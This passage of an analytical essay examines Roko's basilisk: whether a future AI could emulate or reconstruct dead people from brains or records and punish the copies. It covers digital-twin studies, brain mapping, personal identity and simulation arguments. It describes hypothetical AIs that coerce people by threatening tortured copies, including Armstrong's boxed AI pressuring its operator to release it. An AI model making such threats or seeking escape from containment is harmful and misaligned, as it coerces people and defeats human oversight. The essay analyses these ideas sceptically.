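An imitation of a person needs only what they wrote, said or answered in surveys. A language model reads this material and responds to new questions as the person might have. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls this a simulation, meaning a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes that led to them. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those processes at some chosen level of detail.

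A language model trained on someone's diary, for example, could copy the author's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the author's brain would either recall the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain.

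Researchers have built imitations like this, known as digital twins, and compared them with the people they imitate. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to answer questions as that person. The 2024 version of the study reported 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, meaning that the model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. The researchers used this comparison because people often change their answers when asked twice.

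The current version of the study, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, shows how much that calculation can make predictions look better than they are. People repeated 79.5% of their own answers. The model matched 69.4% of their answers when it had the interview, and 72.8% when it also had their answers to other survey questions. But choosing the most common answer to each question, without knowing anything about the individual, matched 59.3%, which would count as 75% accuracy when divided by 79.5%.

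A second group of researchers found much less benefit from knowing about the individual. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a dataset of answers from 2,058 Americans, who each spent about 2.4 hours on 500 questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. Accuracy here measures how close the digital twin's answer is to the person's. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833. The correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people, with 1 being perfect.

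| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows is not statistically significant. The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to, because Park and colleagues mostly asked about general attitudes, which a long interview is likely to touch on, while Peng and colleagues often presented people with unfamiliar situations. Park and colleagues probably also used a stronger model.

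But even their twins were bad at predicting decisions about money. Participants played five games with real payments, including one in which they chose how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins based on both interviews and surveys were wrong by 0.29 on average, slightly more than the 0.28 error from assuming that everyone made the average choice. An AI trying to find out whether someone had donated in 2010 would do much better to look for a record of the payment.

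The participants in these studies had also spent hours describing themselves to the researchers. Most dead people left no such record. Even a very good imitation might produce the right words without experiencing anything, in which case rewarding or punishing it would not achieve the AI's goal.

### Emulating a scanned brain

An emulation starts from a physical brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To turn the map into a running simulation, researchers have to add rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs.

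The fruit fly is the most complex animal for which anyone has done all this. In 2024, researchers published a map of an adult female's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the connections between neurons. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems showed a model based on this map controlling a virtual fly, which walked, cleaned its head and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one. It adds that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part, which connects the brain to the body.

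*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, distinguishes the parts of a fly-brain model that came from the fly from those the researchers added. The map supplied the wiring and the number of contacts between each pair of neurons. Another program predicted from the images which chemical each synapse uses. The researchers gave every neuron the same electrical properties, since nobody can measure them cell by cell. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly extend its proboscis to feed. They then tested the model's predictions by activating the corresponding neurons in live flies, and found that some predictions were right and others were wrong.

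All healthy flies extend the proboscis towards sugar, but an emulation of a particular person would have to preserve what makes that person different from others. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right. A better test of this would be to record which way a fly tends to turn, scan its brain and see whether the emulation has the same tendency.

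Larger simulations also tend to represent a typical brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its builders took the biological details from general databases of mouse cells and connections. Another team has run a network with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated its connections from scans that divide the brain into 3-millimetre cubes, which are far too coarse to show individual synapses.

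The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes) of data. Software found about 16,000 cells, but reviewers had fully corrected only 104 when the data came out, spending more than three and a half hours on each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of an entire human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes. Taking them within ten years would require about 30,000 electron microscopes.

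These costs are falling. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost at least $7 billion and could take 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates $100 million and about five years. Researchers can now swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so light microscopes can image it, and tag neurons with coloured proteins to tell them apart. AI has also become much better at correcting errors in the tracing of neurons. The essay predicts the first human emulation within the next few decades.

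But a map would not be enough. Researchers can tune a model of a fish or a fly by recording its neurons while the animal is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible, so researchers emulating a human brain would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure, and nobody knows how to do this reliably. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) reported on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Doubts remain about whether it is feasible or would be useful.

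If someone's brain is frozen and in good condition, the delay might not matter, because the AI could wait for the technology. But it could not emulate a brain that no longer exists.

### How much the records leave out

A rough calculation shows how much less information ordinary records contain than a brain does. A common low estimate is that a human brain has 10^14 (100 trillion) synapses. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how much information each synapse can store. In tissue from the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, they found 17 cases in which one neuron had made two synapses on the same branch of another. Both synapses in a pair had the same history of activity, so they should have been equally strong. Their sizes, which are a good guide to strength, typically varied by only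 about 8%. The largest synapses in the whole sample were about 60 times the size of the smallest, and with so little variation within pairs, that range has room for about 26 distinguishable strengths. Each synapse could therefore store about 4.7 bits, since 2^4.7 is about 26.

For the whole brain, this gives

10^14 × 4.7 bits = 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes

Now suppose that someone makes 1,000 payments a year for 60 years, and that each record takes up 100 bytes:

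60 × 1,000 × 100 bytes = 6 megabytes

The brain's figure is about ten million times larger.

The true figure for the brain could be much higher. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and the upper end would raise the total to 590 terabytes. The calculation also leaves out the wiring. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) counts the storage needed to identify the neurons and contact points at each synapse. Identifying only the receiving neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits per synapse, which would add 450 terabytes for 10^14 synapses. A more efficient code would need less, because neurons do not connect at random.

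But the AI might need only a small part of this. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* distinguishes what an ideal observer could read from a synapse from what a network of neurons can store and safely retrieve. Much of what the brain does, such as controlling breathing and detecting visual edges, is also common to nearly everyone. An AI that had studied other brains could fill in those parts without any information about the individual.

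In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that people remember about a billion bits over a lifetime, based on experiments on how fast they take in information and how fast they forget it. That is 125 megabytes, which is roughly 20 times the size of the payment records but can be less than a few minutes of phone video.

The content of the records matters more than the size of the gap, which does not by itself show that the records are insufficient. Sixty thousand payments could show where Helen, who refused to donate in 2010 and died in 2040, bought lunch on most days of her adult life, but not what she talked about while she ate. An hour of video of her garden would take up far more space and reveal even less about her.

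### Guessing a mind that fits the records

An AI without Helen's brain could still combine her records with detailed knowledge of how human minds develop, perhaps learned from thousands of scanned brains. It could produce a complete mind that would plausibly have led her life. This mind would have memories, unlike a digital twin that only answers questions, but the AI would have had to invent many of them.

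Suppose the records show that Helen took a train to York every August. The AI might guess that she had a sister there and give the new mind memories of visiting her sister for thirty summers. In fact, Helen went for a music festival. A surviving message about the festival would correct this mistake, but many of her thoughts and conversations would have left no record. Her DNA would not supply them either, since identical twins have almost the same DNA but different memories.

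The AI could test its guess by holding back some of the records and checking whether the new mind predicted them. If the mind correctly predicted what Helen bought in 2025, that would be evidence that it behaved like her, but much weaker evidence that it had her memories, since people can buy the same things for different reasons. Models of the brain have a similar problem. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that different settings for neurons and synapses can produce similar activity, so a model that matches the recordings may still have the wrong mechanism.

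The gaps are likely to include the facts that matter most under Roko's rule. Helen may have refused to donate because she distrusted the charity, or because she had never heard of the risks. If the records don't show which, the AI has to choose a reason for her, and the new mind will sincerely remember it. The new mind might confess that it knew about the future AI and ignored it, but the confession would be worthless as evidence because the AI wrote the memory.

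### Running very many possible minds

The last approach is to run every possible human mind, so that the AI would not have to choose one. Helen's would be among them, and the AI would not need any records. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler similarly argued that a civilisation in the far future could bring back everyone who had ever lived by simulating every possible variant of our world. His plan depended on the universe eventually collapsing, which he thought would provide unlimited computing power. Since 1998, however, astronomers have found strong evidence that the universe's expansion is speeding up.

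Without unlimited computing power, there are far too many possible minds to go through them all. If each of 10^14 synapses can have 26 strengths, there are 26^(10^14) combinations, even if the wiring never changes. Written out, that number has about 141 trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81 digits.

Records would help very little. Six megabytes of records is 48 million bits, and each bit can at best halve the number of candidates. All of them would remove about 14 million digits from a number that has 141 trillion digits. If a person remembers only a billion bits, as Landauer estimated, the number of possible sets of memories would have about 301 million digits, and perfect use of the records would still leave 287 million.

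Most of those combinations would be nothing like a working human mind, so the AI could run only the plausible ones. Each would still be a guess, and the AI could not recognise the right one. Suppose it ran a million plausible Helens and punished them all. At least 999,999 of them would not have existed in 2010, so they could not have refused anything then. Punishing them all would also take about a million times as many resources as punishing one, without giving anybody in 2010 a stronger reason to donate. If the AI settled for a mind that was merely close to Helen's, it would need far fewer attempts, but it still could not tell which ones were close.

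### Whether the information is really gone

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* objects that accurately simulating a dead person would take an enormous amount of data, which would no longer exist and which nobody could reconstruct without reversing entropy. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of disorder. When a brain burns, the molecules that made up its synapses scatter into the air.

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who has written in defence of preserving people at low temperatures, proposed an information-theoretic definition of death. Under this definition, a person whose heart has stopped is dead only if the structures that hold their memories and personality are so badly disrupted that no technology could recover them, even in principle. Similarly, a patient reader can put a shredded letter back together, but can't recover a letter after someone has burned it and stirred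 the ashes.

By this standard, someone whose brain was well preserved might not be dead yet, while someone who was cremated certainly seems to be. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, an American charity, awarded a prize to a company that had preserved a pig's brain so well that its synapses were still visible under an electron microscope. The process uses a chemical fixative, so the brain can't be revived as living tissue, but a future AI might be able to scan it. It is much less certain how well older methods preserved the people already in storage.

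Some writers on ancestor simulation, the idea of re-creating the past and its people, reply that nobody is beyond recovery. The basic laws of physics work backwards as well as forwards, so in principle the present state of every particle determines where it came from. One online proposal is to take the Earth apart, measure its atoms and calculate backwards until the brains of the dead reappear. The proposal estimates that the quantum computers would need about a third of the mass of Jupiter, and that about five billion years remain before the Sun destroys the Earth.

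By the proposal's own account, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of particles in the worst case, and the Earth has about 10^50 atoms. The proposal relies on a faster method that researchers have demonstrated only with single particles of light. It is also impossible to determine the complete quantum state of a system from a single copy of it. Some of the information has already left the Earth in the heat it constantly gives off as infrared light. The light that escaped into space in 2040 will be ten light years away by 2050, and nothing the AI sends after it could catch up.

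So the information may still exist somewhere in the universe, but an AI on Earth could not collect it. Calling this problem "reversing entropy" is slightly misleading, since even a freezer lowers the entropy of its contents. The AI would fail because it did not know where everything had been. RationalWiki's objection is therefore very strong against exactly rebuilding someone who left only records, but it does not apply to a well-preserved brain.

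A more modest reply is that the AI does not need to rebuild the mind exactly. People forget most of what happens to them and remain themselves, so a rebuilt mind with some details missing or wrong might still be close enough. How close it would have to be depends on what makes someone the same person.

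## Would a copy be the person who acted?

Popular accounts of the basilisk usually give only one line to the idea that a copy of you would be you. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* repeats a version from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in which "a perfect copy of your mind would essentially be you", so making one amounts to bringing you back to life. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* states the premise more bluntly ("You are your clones"), but its author rejects the premise.

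A copy could "be you" in two senses. It could be exactly like you, which philosophers call qualitative identity, or it could be one and the same thing as you, which they call numerical identity. Two new coins can be exactly alike and still be two coins. In *Mind Uploading* (2014, a shortened reprint of a 2010 article), Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone kills the twin, Chalmers survives. So even perfect likeness doesn't make a copy the same person. Something else has to connect the two, and theories of personal identity disagree about what.

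Three hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. In the first, Daniel refused to donate in 2010 and died in 2040. Technicians preserved his brain well enough for the AI to run one exact emulation of it in 2050. In the second, Helen also refused but left only records, so the AI builds a model of her with most of her memories missing or invented. In the third, the AI runs a thousand exact emulations of Daniel at once. All of these copies are assumed to be conscious.

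### One emulation of a preserved brain

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century accept some version of the psychological-continuity view. A simple version, on which you are whichever past person's experiences you can remember, leads to a contradiction. Suppose a student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, but in old age she remembers only her career. The old woman would then be the same person as the lawyer, and the lawyer would be the same person as the student, but the old woman would not be the same person as the student.

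Later versions therefore allow overlapping chains, and they count beliefs, intentions and character as well as memories. Daniel could forget Roko's post entirely by 2040 and still be the man who read it. The links must also be causal, so a later mental state counts only if it exists largely because of earlier ones, and in the right way.

The emulation remembers Daniel's childhood because the AI scanned the memories stored in Daniel's brain. Philosophers disagree about whether memories copied this way can make the emulation Daniel. Sydney Shoemaker thought a person could move to another body by having the contents of their brain copied into that body's brain, and Peter Unger denied it. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit discusses a similar case, in which a machine scans him on Earth and builds a Replica of him on Mars. The Replica is not Parfit if being the same person requires having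 the same body, but some psychological views imply that it is him.

On the biological view, each of us is a living organism and lasts only as long as that organism does. Daniel's organism died in 2040, so the emulation is someone new who has his memories. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, Olson (2022) doubts that transferring information could ever move a human being into a computer.

The biological view is stronger than supporters of uploading tend to admit. A human organism is sitting in your chair, and it seems able to think. If you are not that organism, there are two thinkers in the chair, and it is hard to see how you could know which one you are. We also ordinarily believe that each of us was once a foetus, although nobody is psychologically continuous with a twelve-week foetus. The main objection is about brain transplants. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, the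 person who woke up would have your memories and be sure of being you, but the biological view implies that you would stay behind, without a brain. Its defenders generally admit that this is hard to accept.

Chalmers gives an argument on each side about a man called Dave. In the first, a scanner copies Dave's brain into a computer without harming the brain. The man who gets up from the scanner keeps Dave's house and friends, and it seems natural to say that he is Dave and the program is a copy. If the program isn't Dave when his brain survives, it is hard to see why destroying the brain would make the program Dave.

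In the other argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It would be strange to say that Dave died in any particular month, so after 100 months he seems to have survived as a fully electronic system. The surgeons could do the same work over hours, minutes, or all at once. If speed makes no difference, Dave also survives an instant upload.

The two conclusions contradict each other. Chalmers leans towards survival, but says he would hesitate to be uploaded by a method that destroyed his brain. He thinks the best reply to the argument from gradual replacement is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one may remain the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. This reply is particularly damaging in Daniel's case because his brain stopped working in 2040, ten years before the AI built the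 emulation, and only preserved tissue connected the two.

### A model built from records

Chalmers calls the attempt to bring someone back from records "reconstructive uploading". The records might include brain scans, genetic material, videos, the person's writings and what other people say about them. He thinks a superintelligent AI might get surprisingly far with these, because human minds are similar enough to limit the possibilities. If an AI reconstructed Einstein, he says, a pessimist would say it had at best made a copy, while an optimist would compare the result to Einstein waking from a long coma. Chalmers expects people to judge this case much as they judge ordinary uploading.

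But he is asking about a reconstruction that works just as Einstein's brain did, and the model of Helen falls far short of that. Suppose it remembers the music festival in York because her message about it survived. Her experience then indirectly caused the memory. The model also remembers hearing a song there, but the AI made up that detail. Even if Helen did hear that song, her hearing it did not produce the model's memory. On a view that requires psychological connections, lucky guesses don't count, and most of this model consists of guesses.

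Accurate memories also would not settle whether a copy was the person who acted. The encyclopedia's *Personal Identity* gives an example from Bernard Williams in which someone replaces all of Charlie's memories with accurate ones from the life of Guy Fawkes. We could say that Fawkes had come back, or that this was still Charlie, with memories that misled him about who he was.

People with severe amnesia are still themselves, and a defender of the model might cite them. But they still have the same living body and brain, and usually much of their old temperament and many of their skills. Helen's model has no part of her brain, and the AI has guessed most of her temperament too.

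In 2010 Chalmers raised a further difficulty. If he had a perfect twin, a reconstruction of him would be just as good a reconstruction of the twin. He suggested that a defender could reply that a model based on his scans is causally linked to him and not to his twin. But if the two sets of scans were exactly alike, it would be odd for the choice between them to decide who woke up. A similar problem arises for Helen even without a twin, because her records would fit a vast number of people who never existed.

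### A thousand copies at once

If psychological continuity alone made a copy the same person, each of the thousand emulations would be Daniel. But then they would also have to be the same person as each other, and they are separate minds. Philosophers usually discuss this problem with a case called fission, in which surgeons transplant the two halves of someone's brain into two different bodies.

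One solution is that there were several people all along. David Lewis defended a view on which people who will later separate share the earlier part of their lives, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. If the AI ran a thousand emulations of Daniel in 2050, then on this view a thousand people refused to donate in 2010, all in one body and all thinking they were one man. Each emulation would be one of the people who refused. However, the number of people in Daniel's kitchen in 2010 would then depend on how many emulations the AI ran in 2050.

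The more common solution is a no-branching condition, under which a later person is you only if nobody else is psychologically continuous with you at the same time. A single emulation could then be Daniel, but if a thousand existed at once, none of them would be. Gustafsson (2018) argues in *Non-branching personal persistence* that earlier formulations of this condition all fail, and proposes a new one.

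The condition has strange results. Suppose the AI has run one emulation of Daniel for a year and then switches on another in a different building. The first emulation stops being Daniel, although nobody has touched it. Or suppose Daniel had believed in 2010 that the AI would punish a single emulation of him. He could have escaped by arranging for someone to run a second one, because then neither would be him, but it is hard to believe that this should have reassured him.

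Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is being psychologically continuous or connected with someone in the future, even if that person is not you. When someone's brain divides, he thought, the person ceases to exist, but this need not be anything like as bad as ordinary death, because two people will carry on with the same memories and plans. On this view, Daniel had the same kind of reason to care about each of the thousand emulations as he had to care about his own future. If the AI had instead built a model of him like the one it built of Helen, he would have had much less reason to care about it, because so few of its mental states would have come from his.

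On the biological view, none of the thousand copies is Daniel, because none of them is the organism that died in 2040. The same would be true if the AI ran only one copy.

### What philosophers and cryonics supporters say

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed professional philosophers in late 2020. It asked them whether mind uploading, described in its *Survey questions* as "brain replaced by digital emulation", was survival or death. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards death, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18.4% gave some other answer.

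In the same survey, philosophers were much more evenly divided about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter, with 40.1% calling it death and 35.2% survival. Some evidently think it matters whether the copy has a human brain. They may doubt that a computer could be conscious at all, in which case they would count uploading as death for reasons that have little to do with identity. In the survey, 39.2% said some future AI systems would be conscious, and 26.8% rejected the idea.

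The psychological view was the most popular theory of personal identity in the 2020 survey, with 43.7%, against 19.1% for the biological view. Many philosophers who accept the psychological view must therefore have declined to call uploading survival. The 2009 survey did not ask about uploading, but it did ask about teletransportation. Chalmers reports that 67% of those who held the psychological view chose survival and 22% chose death, compared with 12% and 70% of those who held the biological view.

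These figures need some caution because only 23% of the philosophers invited in 2020 completed the survey, and those who answered its optional questions may differ from those who skipped them. The question was also about replacing a brain. Presumably fewer philosophers would have said that a person survives as a model built from bank statements and old messages, or as a thousand emulations at once.

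People who hope to be preserved see things differently. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports that 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be in 200 years, after an upload that destroyed their brain, as about themselves today. It calls this baffling and questions whether they would really be as calm about a 1% chance of dying now as about a 1% chance of the upload dying in 200 years. The respondents weren't typical of the public, but a threat against a copy might be more likely to work on people like them.

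### Fearing for a copy

The popular premise treats three questions as one: whether the copy is Daniel, whether Daniel should have feared for it as he would for himself, and whether it deserves anything for what he did. The answers can differ from one another, although it may seem that they must all be yes if the copy is Daniel and all be no if it isn't.

Someone who accepts the no-branching condition and agrees with Parfit would say that none of the thousand emulations is Daniel, but that he should have feared for every one. Olson doubts that an upload would be the original person, but asks whether uploading might still serve our interests just as well. A selfish person could decide that it would, and dread what the AI might do to even a single emulation, while agreeing with Olson that the emulation would be somebody else.

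In *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, Gurba (2023) describes Olson and the philosopher David Shoemaker as holding that numerical identity is irrelevant to moral responsibility and self-concern. On their view, who someone is could depend on biology, while blame and self-concern depend on psychological continuity. Gurba disagrees, arguing that any account of our identity over time has ethical implications.

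A simple test of fear is how much a completely selfish person would pay to prevent something. In 2010, Daniel would have paid a good deal to avoid a painful illness in 2035. If he would have paid as much to spare an emulation the same pain in 2050, he cared about the emulation as he cared about himself, whether or not he thought it would be him. But the test only shows how much he cared, and he might have been wrong to care that much or that little.

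### Does a copy deserve anything?

In the 1690s, John Locke thought we can justly hold people to account only for actions that their present consciousness reaches, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*. He asked how punishing a man for something he did in another life, and could not possibly remember, would differ from simply creating him miserable.

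If the model of Helen has no memory of refusing to donate, Locke's question applies directly, and the AI would just have made someone and then hurt them. If the AI has given the model a vivid memory of refusing, its guilt depends on whether an apparent memory is enough. If it is, the AI could make anyone guilty of anything by editing their mind, and Charlie would deserve punishment for the Gunpowder Plot. If guilt requires a real memory, which comes from having done the thing, the model isn't guilty, because its memory came from the AI.

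The emulation of Daniel is harder to dismiss, because its memory of refusing does come from his refusal. The encyclopedia's *Personal Identity* describes a machine that scans a person in one box and assembles a perfect duplicate in another. If a driver used it the evening after he was caught speeding, both men would remember the speed camera flashing, but a court that could tell them apart would fine the one who had been in the car. If the original driver died the next morning, few people would want the court to fine the duplicate instead, because he had not been driving.

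A defender of punishing the emulation could say that the driver's death matters because it leaves the duplicate as the only person who continues his life. A no-branching condition can have this result. But it would also mean that the duplicate could become guilty of speeding because somebody else had died, which seems a poor reason to punish him.

People can be responsible for things they did not do. In *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015), the philosopher Jeff Sebo argues that this is so common that we could be responsible for most of our past actions even if each of us, as an agent, lasted only a few seconds. If he is right, the emulation could be responsible for Daniel's refusal even if it is not Daniel. But the clearest cases of responsibility for what others did involve putting something right, as when a new owner has to clean up a site that the previous owner polluted.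 Daniel's refusal left nothing for his emulation to put right, and the AI in Roko's argument would make the emulation suffer.

With a thousand emulations, the AI must also decide how much punishment or reward each should get. Suppose Daniel deserved a year in prison. If each emulation serves a year, one refusal has led to a thousand years of imprisonment. If they share the sentence equally, each serves less than nine hours. Or the AI could imprison one and let the other 999 go, although they all remember the refusal equally well. If Daniel had instead given $1,000 and the AI wanted to repay him, it could give each emulation $1,000, for a total of a million dollars, or give each a dollar. The AI can avoid this problem by running just one emulation. But the right treatment of each emulation depends on how many others exist, which suggests that they do not simply inherit what Daniel deserved.

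### Punishing a copy because the original imagined one

A LessWrong user asked whether it could ever be rational to threaten or punish a copy of someone from the past because the original had imagined having a future copy. Horosphere, another user, who has argued that the basilisk may work on humans, saw no reason why not. Horosphere suggested that if the logical connection between the person and the AI justifies carrying out a threat, it should not matter how that connection is embedded in the world of causes and effects.

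Horosphere is right that a logical decision theory does not require the AI to punish the same body that refused. If Daniel could have predicted the AI's conduct accurately, and if his decision had depended on that prediction, the AI might in principle have a reason to carry out a threat against his emulation. But imagining a duplicate does not give the AI that reason, because Daniel might have pictured the emulation in detail and felt nothing, or felt sorry for it and refused anyway. Unlike a threat against a living person, a threat against an emulation also requires the person to care what happens to the copy.

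The extra condition can make the threat a net loss for the AI. In the earlier example, sincerity raised each person's chance of helping by 0.02, which was worth 20 to the AI, for an expected loss of 9. Suppose the AI can punish only emulations, and people respond only if they regard an emulation as survival. If 27.5% of them do, as the philosophers did, the average rise in the chance of help is 0.02 × 0.275 = 0.0055. This is worth 5.5 to the AI, less than the expected loss of 9. The AI could still gain overall by threatening only the people who hold this view, if it could identify them. Making an emulation would probably also take more resources than punishing someone who is still alive.

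A commenter under *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* pointed out that if a copy counts as the original, an AI that can accurately copy the dead can save the people who died before it existed, so it has much less reason to punish anyone for the delay. If its copies are inaccurate, it would be punishing someone other than the person who acted. This is a good argument against expecting punishment from an AI that can rebuild anybody from records, but it doesn't work for one that can emulate only preserved brains, since most of the people who died before it existed would still be lost. Even an AI that could bring everyone back might regret what they had suffered before they died.

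### Caring about a copy who is somebody else

A threat against a copy could influence even someone who was sure that the copy would be a different person, because people care about what happens to others. RationalWiki correctly objects that such a person has no selfish reason to care, but they may have an unselfish one. Daniel might have pitied any conscious being that the AI meant to hurt, and felt worse about one that would suffer because of his decision. He might also have been glad to think that his donation would give a copy a pleasant life.

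It is unclear how much a copy's likeness to the original person would add to a threat. Another commenter under *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* said he cared most about himself, then family and friends, then everyone else, with his clones below all of them, just above "Hitler-types". He said threatening his family would work much better than threatening his clones. A third commenter said he would feel no more responsible for someone who shared his past than for an innocent bystander, and perhaps less.

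Defending the threat in this way gives up the claim that the AI would be punishing the person who refused. Daniel would be dead, and the emulation, which did nothing in 2010, would be a hostage. Like the daughter whose father refused to donate, it would suffer so that the AI could put pressure on somebody else. Daniel would have had a reason to care about the emulation, but not to fear for himself. If concern for others is enough, the AI would not need to preserve his brain or reconstruct anyone from records. It could threaten any conscious being Daniel cared about, including one that didn't resemble him.

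## Might the person choosing already be in a simulation?

When the AI makes a copy after the original has chosen, the original can fear the punishment only by caring about the copy. In another version of the argument, each copy starts from a point before the choice. Suppose Daniel refused to donate in 2010, and in 2050 the AI runs 999 emulated copies of him as he was on the evening before he decided. Each copy remembers his life up to that evening, believes it is 2010 and is about to choose. The AI punishes any copy that refuses.

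A man who seems to be Daniel in 2010 now has something to fear for himself, because he might already be a copy, and then the punishment would lie in his own future. He can fear this without believing that a copy of him would be him, or caring what happens to copies. Philosophers call it self-locating uncertainty when someone doesn't know which of several observers with the same evidence they are.

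### Bostrom's three alternatives

The best-known reason for taking this possibility seriously is the simulation argument, published by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003. It concerns ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilisation re-creates human history in enough detail for the people in it to be conscious. Bostrom estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate every thought in human history using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second.

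Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims must be true: almost no civilisations at our stage survive to build computers powerful enough to simulate their ancestors, almost none of those that do are interested in running such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. If one civilisation in a thousand built these computers, and each of those ran a million simulated histories, there would be 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, and about 99.9% of people would be living in simulations.

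Bostrom's argument does not show that we are in a simulation. He thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among the three claims. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objected in 2013 that the argument depends on selective scepticism. He said that accepting it means trusting our evidence about how powerful computers can become while doubting our evidence that we have ordinary physical bodies, although we gathered both in the same world.

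Even if the third claim is true, we can't infer from it what the simulators want. Historians might run most of the simulations and never punish anybody. The basilisk argument depends on simulators who will punish this particular choice.

### The boxed AI and Dr. Evil

In a 2010 LessWrong post called "The AI in a box boxes you", AI researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI that threatens its operator. The AI is locked in a computer and can communicate only through a text screen, but the operator can release it by pressing a button. In the opening reposted on Pearltrees' *AI Box Experiments*, the AI threatens to make "several million perfect conscious copies of you" and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It says the copies will start in the situation the operator was in five minutes ago, and it will torture only those that decide not to release it. It then asks how sure the operator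 is that they are outside the box.

Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) had already analysed a similar threat. Dr. Evil is preparing to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and that the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

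Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates and knows that nobody can reach his base. But he and his duplicate both remember growing up as Dr. Evil, so he can't use those memories to work out which one he is. Elga concludes that he should consider himself equally likely to be either one, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. This reasoning doesn't assume that the duplicate is Dr. Evil.

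### What 99.9% takes for granted

If Daniel knows that there are N copies and one original, all with the same evidence, and he divides his confidence evenly among them, the chance that he is a copy is

N / (N + 1)

For 999 copies this is 999 / 1,000, or 99.9%. A single copy would make it 50%.

The calculation assumes that the copies exist. Dr. Evil knows this because he trusts the message, but Daniel has only read an argument that an AI might make copies one day. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that 999 copies exist, and doesn't change that figure when he considers his own position, his chance of being a copy is 0.01 × 0.999, or just under 1%.

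Elga's principle gives Daniel no added reason to suspect that he is in a simulation. Elga recommends equal confidence only between people with indistinguishable experiences in the same possible world. He calls it absurd to extend the rule to different possible worlds, because you would then have to consider yourself as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person. His example of a reasonable worry, taken from the philosopher Hartry Field, is a maintenance man dusting brains in vats who notices that they are all receiving the experiences of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. Daniel has seen no comparable evidence that he is in a simulation.

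The copies must also be conscious. If emulations cannot be conscious, anyone who experiences uncertainty about who they are can conclude that they are not an emulation. Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, criticises a related idea from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which an AI makes a thousand copies of a conscious being and then gives them slightly different experiences. Heinen objects that we do not understand consciousness well enough to assume that it is mathematical and can be duplicated.

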